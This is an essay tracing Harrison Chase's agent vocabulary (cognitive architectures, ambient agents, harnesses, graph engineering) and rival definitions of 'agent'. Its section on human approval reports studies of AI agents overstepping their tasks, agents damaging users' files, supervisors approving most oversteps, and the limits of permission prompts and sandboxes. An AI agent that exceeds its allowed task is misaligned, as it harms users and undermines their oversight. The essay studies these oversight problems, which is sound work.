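Much of the early use of "cognitive architecture" outside LangChain came from Sequoia Capital, which LangChain named as an existing investor in 2025. Sequoia's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* (2024) took both the term and the definition of an agent from a podcast interview with Chase. In October 2024, its *Generative AI's Act o1* predicted applications with "novel cognitive architectures". These essays may have spread the phrase among founders, but they aren't independent evidence that anyone found it useful.

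Google's publications provide better evidence. *Agents*, a white paper dated September 2024 (Wiesinger, Marlow and Vuskovic, 2024), has a section called "Cognitive architectures: How agents operate". It appeared two months after Chase's definition and a year after CoALA, so the heading could have come from either. An undated Google Cloud page, *Core concepts of AI agents*, has the heading "Robust cognitive architectures". *Introduction to Agents*, a Google white paper from November 2025 (Blount, Gulli and colleagues, 2025), doesn't follow Chase's levels. It sets out five of its own, from a "core reasoning system" to a "self-evolving system", with teams of agents as the fourth. Google was no longer a disinterested party by then, because CapitalG, an investment fund of its parent company, had bought into LangChain in October 2025.

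Among smaller companies, Docket, which sells AI agents, advertises a "custom cognitive architecture" as better than "GPT + Tools". This is Chase's argument in nearly his own words, and the best sign that his sense of the term reached the market, though Docket's page gives no source for the phrase. JumpCloud's glossary entry *What Is Cognitive Architecture in AI?*, updated in May 2026, defines the term by memory, planning and reflection, which is closer to CoALA's definition.

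Researchers were still using the term "cognitive architecture" in 2026, and they traced it to cognitive science. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) uses CoALA as its theoretical basis. *PsychoAgent* (2026), which proposes an agent whose memory weighs emotional significance, also cites CoALA. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures, including Soar, with modern agent software. It lists LangGraph as a "runtime", the software that runs an agent, leaving the term "cognitive architecture" for the older systems.

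Practitioners could also make Chase's distinction without using his terms. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer at the company Imprint describes being convinced at first that a model with tools could handle any workflow, then deciding that ordinary software was simpler, cheaper and faster for some of them. The engineer calls the two approaches "code-driven" and "LLM-driven". Those labels need no explanation, which may be one reason "cognitive architecture" didn't displace them.

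Chase came to use "cognitive architecture" for a narrower group of systems. In 2024 he had expected models to improve at planning, but not enough to make a plain loop the best design. In Sequoia Capital's *LangChain's Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, he argued that if step B must always follow step A, fixing the order in code is cheaper and more reliable than prompting a model to follow it. But he expected elaborate general-purpose planning routines to disappear as developers trained models to plan.

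By 2026 the loop had done better than Chase expected, and OpenAI's bet had largely paid off. In a talk that year, Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he put the loop at the core of "pretty much every agent out there today". He described explicit cognitive architectures as a common method of 2023 and 2024, when models "weren't good enough to run in a loop". His argument about predictability still held in some cases. He said that customers in financial services had found LangChain's general-purpose agent "way too scary" and wanted a custom architecture they could control. He was also making his case for ownership under a new slogan, which he explained in *What does it mean to "own your intelligence"?* (2026).

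### What counts as an agent

In LangChain's *What is an agent?* (June 2024), Chase defined an agent as a system that "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which the program's steps run. He immediately noted that a system whose model only picks one of two paths meets this definition, though few people would call it an agent.

Andrew Ng, with whom Chase had taught the LangChain course, had proposed that people stop arguing over which systems were true agents and accept that "there are different degrees to which systems can be agentic". Chase agreed, and no longer had to defend a boundary between agents and other systems. He wrote that a system is more agentic the more an LLM decides how it can behave. He had already used the word "agentic" in his November essay and had shown the six levels a month before that.

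Chase argued that the scale was useful because more agentic systems are harder to build, run, test and monitor. Counting the possible paths through a system supports his point about testing. A router with three branches has three paths to check, while a loop that picks one of three actions each round and can stop after any of up to five rounds has 363 paths (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). But LangChain made tools for every difficulty he listed, and he ended by recommending LangGraph and LangSmith.

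Chase had placed systems on a scale, but Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divided them into two categories. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, calls all of them "agentic systems" and distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Willison, in a post also titled *Building effective agents*, praised it for stating a definition and then keeping to it.

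The line between workflows and agents isn't always clear. Anthropic describes a design in which a central model breaks up a job and hands the parts to other models. It calls this a workflow, though it says that nobody can define the parts in advance. By Chase's definition the design would count as an agent, because the central model decides the control flow.

Simon Willison, the programmer who had described natbot in 2022, spent years collecting definitions of "agent" and avoiding the word. He asked for definitions on Twitter, got 211, and had Google's Gemini model sort them into 13 groups. His *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"* include OpenAI's "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user" and the researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison with an employee or intern. A textbook definition in the collection covers worms, thermostats and countries. At a later AI Engineer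 conference, Solomon Hykes defined an agent as "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop".

In September 2025, Willison settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025). He shortened this in an October post to "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping condition. Willison didn't require that a user set the goal, because one model can now give another its task. The September post credits Anthropic with settling on "tools in a loop" and doesn't mention Chase. It also quotes a November 2023 joke that defines an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective", seven months before Chase published his definition.

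A simple email router is an agent under some of these definitions but not others. The program calls a model once per message, only to label it sales, support or spam, and then forwards the message to the matching inbox.

- By Chase's definition it is an agent, since the model decides which branch runs. On his scale it is only slightly agentic.
- Anthropic would call it a workflow, because the programmer wrote every path. Sorting customer-service queries is one of its own examples of a workflow.
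- For Willison it isn't an agent, because nothing loops.

If the model can also look up the sender's past orders when it is unsure, read the result, and then either look up something else or choose an inbox, Willison would call the system an agent, and Anthropic probably would too. On Chase's scale, it moves up to a state machine. For someone who has to run the system, this change matters more than the first one. The simple router makes one model call per email, and its owner can test it by counting wrong labels. The second version has no fixed number of calls, and it may make unnecessary lookups before choosing the right inbox. Unlike the other two definitions, Chase's captures the risk that even a single wrong choice can send a customer's complaint to the spam folder.

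In October 2025 Chase moved towards the majority's definition of an agent, describing the tool-calling loop as "now synonymous with 'agents'". He had never placed that loop consistently on his own scale. In November 2023 he put the Assistants API at the top level, although developers chose its tools. By mid-2024 he was reserving that level for systems that could change their own tools, prompts or code, and he classed a loop that the model could end as a state machine, one level below "agent".

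LangChain has kept the older definition. In July 2026, *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) restated it, along with the six levels, on the company's site at the same address as Chase's 2024 essay. Ou also wrote that the industry had not yet agreed on a grading system for autonomy, in effect admitting that Chase's had not become the standard. Ou first wrote that an agent starts when the model chooses the next step, which makes the email router an agent, but a few paragraphs later defined an agent as a model "running in a loop", which excludes the router.

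## Ambient agents and the terms that followed, 2025 to 2026

In September 2023, before he had a name for this kind of agent, Chase told Latent Space that a personal assistant for email and calendars was one of the things he would build if he weren't running LangChain. People expect a chatbot to reply within seconds, but they will wait for an email, so the program has time to check its own work. He thought LangChain's own bots already showed this difference, since the one that answered questions on GitHub probably gave better answers than the one that chatted on the company's website.

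By August 2024 he was building the assistant, and *UX for Agents, Part 2* (Chase, 2024) used it as an example of "ambient agents", which he also called "background agents". *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025), published on 14 January 2025, formally defined the term by two conditions. A person's message must not be the only thing that can start the agent, and several agents must be able to run at once. An ambient agent watches a stream of events, such as arriving emails, and starts work when one comes in. An ordinary chatbot meets neither condition, since it does nothing until someone types and then holds one conversation at a time.

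### Three emails

Chase's assistant can start a separate run for each email. He described three ways in which a run can involve him:

- Notify: a contract arrives for signature through Docusign. The assistant can't sign it, so it flags the email and takes no other action.
- Question: someone invites Chase to a conference. Nothing in the assistant's instructions covers his taste in conferences, so it asks him, then writes the reply from his answer.
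- Review: an email arrives that the assistant can answer. It drafts a reply and stops. Chase can approve the draft, edit it himself, or tell the assistant what to change.

The programmer can enforce review in code by making the program stop before it sends any email. Notifications and questions, however, depend on the model's output. The assistant sends a question about the conference only if the model identifies that the answer is missing, and flags the contract only if the model classifies it as important. If the model wrongly classifies an email as unimportant, the assistant writes no draft, so Chase has nothing to review. He joked to his correspondents that if he had ignored them, it was "definitely the AI agent's fault".

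The assistant first sent its questions through Slack, where Chase spent his working day, but notifications piled up and were easy to lose. LangChain then built the Agent Inbox, a separate page that lists every run waiting for a person. Its designers borrowed from email inboxes and customer-support ticket queues. Chase had already noticed that the name was slightly inaccurate, because the inbox is for humans who help agents, which he called "a bit of a chilling thought".

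A run may wait in the inbox for a minute or a weekend, alongside dozens of others. LangGraph's checkpoints save each run's state, as they did for the shop's refund agent, so Chase can answer the runs in any order.

Saved state alone can't always prevent an agent from repeating an action after a restart. *Ambient Agents*, by agenticmesh, describes a workflow that places holds on customers' accounts and notifies them, and that must survive a restart without doing either twice. If the server crashes just after sending a notice, the last checkpoint may still show the notice as unsent, so the programmer also needs a way to check whether each action has already happened.

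Chase had proposed the inbox as an alternative to chat, but he found another flaw when he used it himself. The agent went back to work in the background after each answer, so making a few small corrections to one email meant waiting several times. LangChain later added a live chat to the inbox, which Chase called "a big unlock" in Sequoia Capital's early 2026 interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*.

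### Does human approval lower the stakes?

Chase gave three reasons for involving people. The first was that approval lowers the stakes: with a required review, "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". He turned this into a formula at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025, crediting many of the ideas to a conversation with Assaf Elovic, head of AI at the software company Monday. According to Chase (2025), in *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*, a company should put an agent into production when

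pV − (1 − p)L > C,

where p is the probability that the agent succeeds, V the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and C the cost of running it.

Suppose an email agent writes a good reply 95% of the time. A good reply saves $2 of someone's time, a bad one costs $100 in lost business, and each run costs 10 cents. Without review, the company loses an average of $3.20 per email. Suppose a reviewer then checks every draft, at a cost of 50 cents each, and catches nine out of ten bad ones. The expected loss from bad replies falls from $5 to 50 cents per email, and the company gains an average of 80 cents per email. If the reviewer catches only half the bad drafts, the company loses $1.20 per email. In this example, the reviewer has to catch about three-quarters of the bad drafts for the company to break even.

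The benefit of approval therefore depends on how carefully people read, and Chase's plans could make careful reading harder. He said at the World's Fair that hundreds of ambient agents could run in the background. If 200 agents each ask for two decisions a day, and each decision takes a minute, one person spends six hours and forty minutes a day answering them. Chase saw part of the problem. He said that involving a human at every step "doesn't provide any value", and recommended that agents do a lot of work and then present a first draft.

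Most published evidence on approval fatigue comes from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these requests, which tianpan.co (2026) cites as a sign of fatigue. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because careful reviewers would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Knowing how many harmful requests users approve would help.

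*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which overstepped the agent's task. The supervisors had explicitly approved most of the oversteps that occurred. Writing rules in advance blocked fewer oversteps than approving actions one by one or having another model review them.

How an agent asks for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Email is easier to review because the reviewer can read the whole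 reply before it goes out.

Email is also harder to sandbox. A sandbox is a sealed-off area where an agent can act without asking, and Anthropic reported that using one cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A sandbox can contain a bad file edit, but an email has to leave it to be useful. The paper also discusses approving a whole plan at once, and screening that interrupts people only for risky actions. Screening is the only option that promises both few interruptions and high security, but in May 2026 no production system used it.

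Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to catch mistakes. Much of their support comes from older research on automation, and they say less about how quickly this happens with agents. If they are right, a person who supervises Chase's assistant instead of writing to customers may eventually know too little about them to notice a bad reply. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating the reviewers, and practice at doing the work by hand.

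### Trust and feedback

Chase's second reason was that people come to trust agents that ask questions and check their ideas, as colleagues do. His evidence for this is weak. In January 2025 he pointed to Devin, a coding agent that people talk to in Slack. At the World's Fair he described a customer who showed a review panel every step of an agent's work in LangSmith, and said the meeting then finished early. The panel may have had good reason to be reassured, but a short meeting doesn't show that it did. Trust can also undermine the first reason, because it affects how closely people check an agent's work, as Salerno and colleagues found when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115.

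The third reason was that an agent needs feedback to learn what its user wants. Chase has some first-hand evidence for this, though only from his own use of one agent. When he rebuilt his email agent in LangChain's no-code Agent Builder, he gave it the same starting prompt and tools but not the memories it had gathered from his corrections. He told Sequoia Capital that the new version "kind of sucks" by comparison, and he hadn't fully switched over. Memory can therefore tie a customer to a product, and Chase called it a potential "moat", meaning a defence against competitors.

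An agent learns less from approvals than from corrections. If Chase changes "Dear Ms Huang" to "Hi Sonya", the agent can learn something definite, but if he approves a draft at the end of a long day, he may like it or may just want to finish work. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. They also want tools to distinguish a rejection of one action from a rejection of the whole approach. Otherwise, if Chase declined one conference, an agent could conclude that he never wants to attend any.

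### Earlier ambient agents and rival names

Chase didn't coin "ambient agent". *Model-Based Default Refinement of Partial Information within an Ambient Agent*, a 2007 workshop paper by Both, Gerritsen and colleagues, used it for software that reacts to people based on incomplete sensor data. The phrase belonged to research on ambient intelligence, which means surroundings that respond to people without their having to operate a visible device. IEEE's *Ambient Intelligence* credits the term "ambient intelligence" to Eli Zelkha at Philips Research in the late 1990s. "Ambient computing" refers to much the same hope that computers will recede into the background.

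Both kinds of agent act without a direct request. The older kind had to use sensors in a room to infer what a person was doing, while Chase's starts with the text of an email. Chase does not mention the earlier research in either of his two posts on ambient agents. His contribution was to apply the phrase to agents built on language models and to specify how they should ask for help.

At Sequoia's AI Ascent conference in 2025, the host introduced ambient agents as "this new concept" that LangChain was "bringing to the world", according to Sequoia Capital's *Ambient Agents and the New Agent Inbox*. Sequoia is an investor in LangChain, so the introduction is as much promotion as evidence. Better evidence comes from the blogger agenticmesh, who has long designed distributed systems and uses the term for a workflow that pauses for hours or days and asks a human manager for missing context. This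 closely matches Chase's design. The blogger also writes that building such agents is "still in its infancy", and guesses that chatbots remain the default because they are easier to ship and demonstrate.

Some writers use "ambient agents" differently from Chase. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, places them among sensors, vehicles and appliances and presents them as an evolution of ubiquitous computing, so its use descends from the older research. Salesforce uses the terms "ambient intelligence" and "always-on" for business software that watches for useful moments without waiting for a prompt. Forkast describes an industry "obsessed with building proactive agents" and argues that users haven't given these agents permission to act unasked.

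The rival names describe slightly different designs. If a programmer asks an agent to rewrite a module and returns two hours later, that is a background or asynchronous agent, but not an ambient one, because a person started it. An agent that starts by itself when a test fails overnight is ambient. "Proactive" covers that case too, but it emphasizes acting unasked, which makes people nervous.

Chase didn't apply the distinction consistently himself. Early in his World's Fair talk, he counted about seven new "ambient agents" for coding that could run for hours. Later in the talk, he said he wouldn't call coding agents ambient, because humans still start them. He preferred "async coding agents", a term from the coding company Factory. He also said his comparison of chat and ambient agents needed a middle column for work that a person starts and then leaves running.

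"Ambient" has not displaced the other names, though nobody can say which is most common without a count of their use. By early 2026, Chase spoke of ambient agents as an idea from about a year before, and mostly discussed "long-horizon agents", Sequoia's name for agents that work for long periods. That name leaves out what starts the agent, which was the first condition in his definition of ambient agents.

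### Context engineering, deep agents and harnesses

In June 2025 Chase published a post called "The rise of 'context engineering'". He defined the practice as building "dynamic systems to provide the right information and tools" to a model. Others were already using the term, and the post's header image came from another developer, Dex Horthy. Chase told Sequoia, "I wish I came up with that term," and said it described everything LangChain had done.

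Chase has a reasonable case for having had the idea first. His 2023 slogan for LangChain was "context-aware reasoning applications", and he opened an essay published between the ambient-agent post and the June one by saying that the hard part of building agents was giving the model appropriate context at each step. This gets harder as a run gets longer. In a single model call, the programmer knows exactly what the prompt contains, but later in an agent's run, earlier steps may have added search results, error messages and parts of files, and the programmer has to decide what to keep.

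"Deep agents" is more closely tied to LangChain, since it is also the name of the company's package. Chase said that in mid-2025 his team noticed that Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus, which could all work for long stretches, ran a model in the same simple loop. These products managed context better than earlier agents had. In his post on deep agents, Chase called the plain tool-calling loop the simplest form of agent and warned that it could produce "shallow" agents. The package adds a planning tool, file storage, summaries of older material, and subagents that handle parts of a job.

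Each addition needs careful instructions. A subagent passes only its final message back to the main agent. LangChain found that some subagents did all the research and then ended with a message like "look at my work above", but the main agent couldn't see that work. The developers had to instruct subagents to put their findings in the final message.

GPT Researcher later replaced its multi-step pipeline with Deep Agents. Chase had cited the project in 2023 as an example of a successful fixed design, so the switch shows how far practice had moved towards the loop. It is weaker evidence of independent adoption, because Elovic, who wrote GPT Researcher, has also written a post with Chase.

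Chase calls Deep Agents an "agent harness". He told Sequoia that a framework supplies abstractions and leaves most choices to the developer, while a harness comes with tools, prompts and a way of managing context already chosen. When the interviewer asked whether a harness was what he had once called a cognitive framework, he agreed. He said the details that developers used to write into a custom cognitive architecture had moved into instructions and tools, while the harness stayed much the same from task to task.

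"Harness" spread well beyond LangChain. Chase pointed to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark whose leaderboard lists the harness and the model separately, so readers can compare two harnesses running the same model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses the word as an ordinary technical term. The 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, which AI Engineer (2026) lists at 562 sessions, devoted its last day to harness engineering. None of this shows that people got the word from Chase. Programmers had long used "test harness" for code that runs another program under controlled conditions.

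In early 2026 Chase predicted that most people wouldn't build their own harnesses, because it was much harder than building a framework, and would use one "from us or from someone else". According to Sequoia Capital, in his later talk on owning your intelligence he recommended customising the harness more the further a task is from what the model saw in training. He still advised keeping common operations such as file editing close to the way each model had learned them. These positions are compatible if most tasks are close to what models saw in training, and LangChain sells products both to developers who use an existing harness and to those who customise one.

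### Graph engineering

The AI Engineer conferences also promoted names for the work. At the 2025 summit, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, argued for "agent engineering". In *Why Agent Engineering*, Wang (2025) presented useful agents as what AI engineers should now deliver. LangChain's website now calls LangSmith "our agent engineering platform". By that June, in *Designing AI-Intensive Applications*, Wang (2025) was recommending a vocabulary of reusable design patterns over arguments about what counts as an agent. About 3,000 people attended the June conference, where Chase also gave his talk on ambient agents.

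New terms kept appearing in 2026. On 7 June the developer Addy Osmani published the essay that popularised "loop engineering", which means giving an agent a goal, a way to check its work and a cycle to repeat until it succeeds. On 18 July the developer Peter Steinberger asked on X whether people were still discussing loops or had moved on to graphs. Within hours Hamel Husain had published a post called "Loop Engineering Is Dead. Enter Graph Engineering.", and by the next day people were offering courses. Turing Post, an AI newsletter that traced this sequence, thought Steinberger was joking.

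LangChain replied within the week. In *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph*, Runkle and Chase (2026) credited a tweet for the term, called it the latest product of "X's AI content factory", and argued that LangGraph had worked this way for three years. LangGraph came out in January 2024, so "three years" is too long unless it counts development before the release. Turing Post points out that programmers had already used state machines and workflow engines for decades.

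Runkle and Chase's example of such a graph is an agent that searches a company's knowledge. One model call classifies the question, subagents search GitHub, Notion and Slack, and a final call combines what they find. The order of the three stages never changes, but each subagent can decide how to search. Runkle and Chase say a single step can now be a complete agent run, because agents have become reliable enough to trust with more of the work.

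Runkle and Chase also explain when not to use a graph. They built their early deep-research agent as a fixed graph but later moved it to a freer loop, because nobody could specify in advance what a good investigation would need. Turing Post similarly advises that many tasks need only one model, one loop and a good stopping condition. It checked a viral claim that graph engineering had replaced RAG at Microsoft, Stanford and Anthropic, with 18% higher accuracy and 85% lower costs. The numbers came from a study of industrial engineering diagrams that used a knowledge graph, a different kind of graph that stores facts and the relationships between them.
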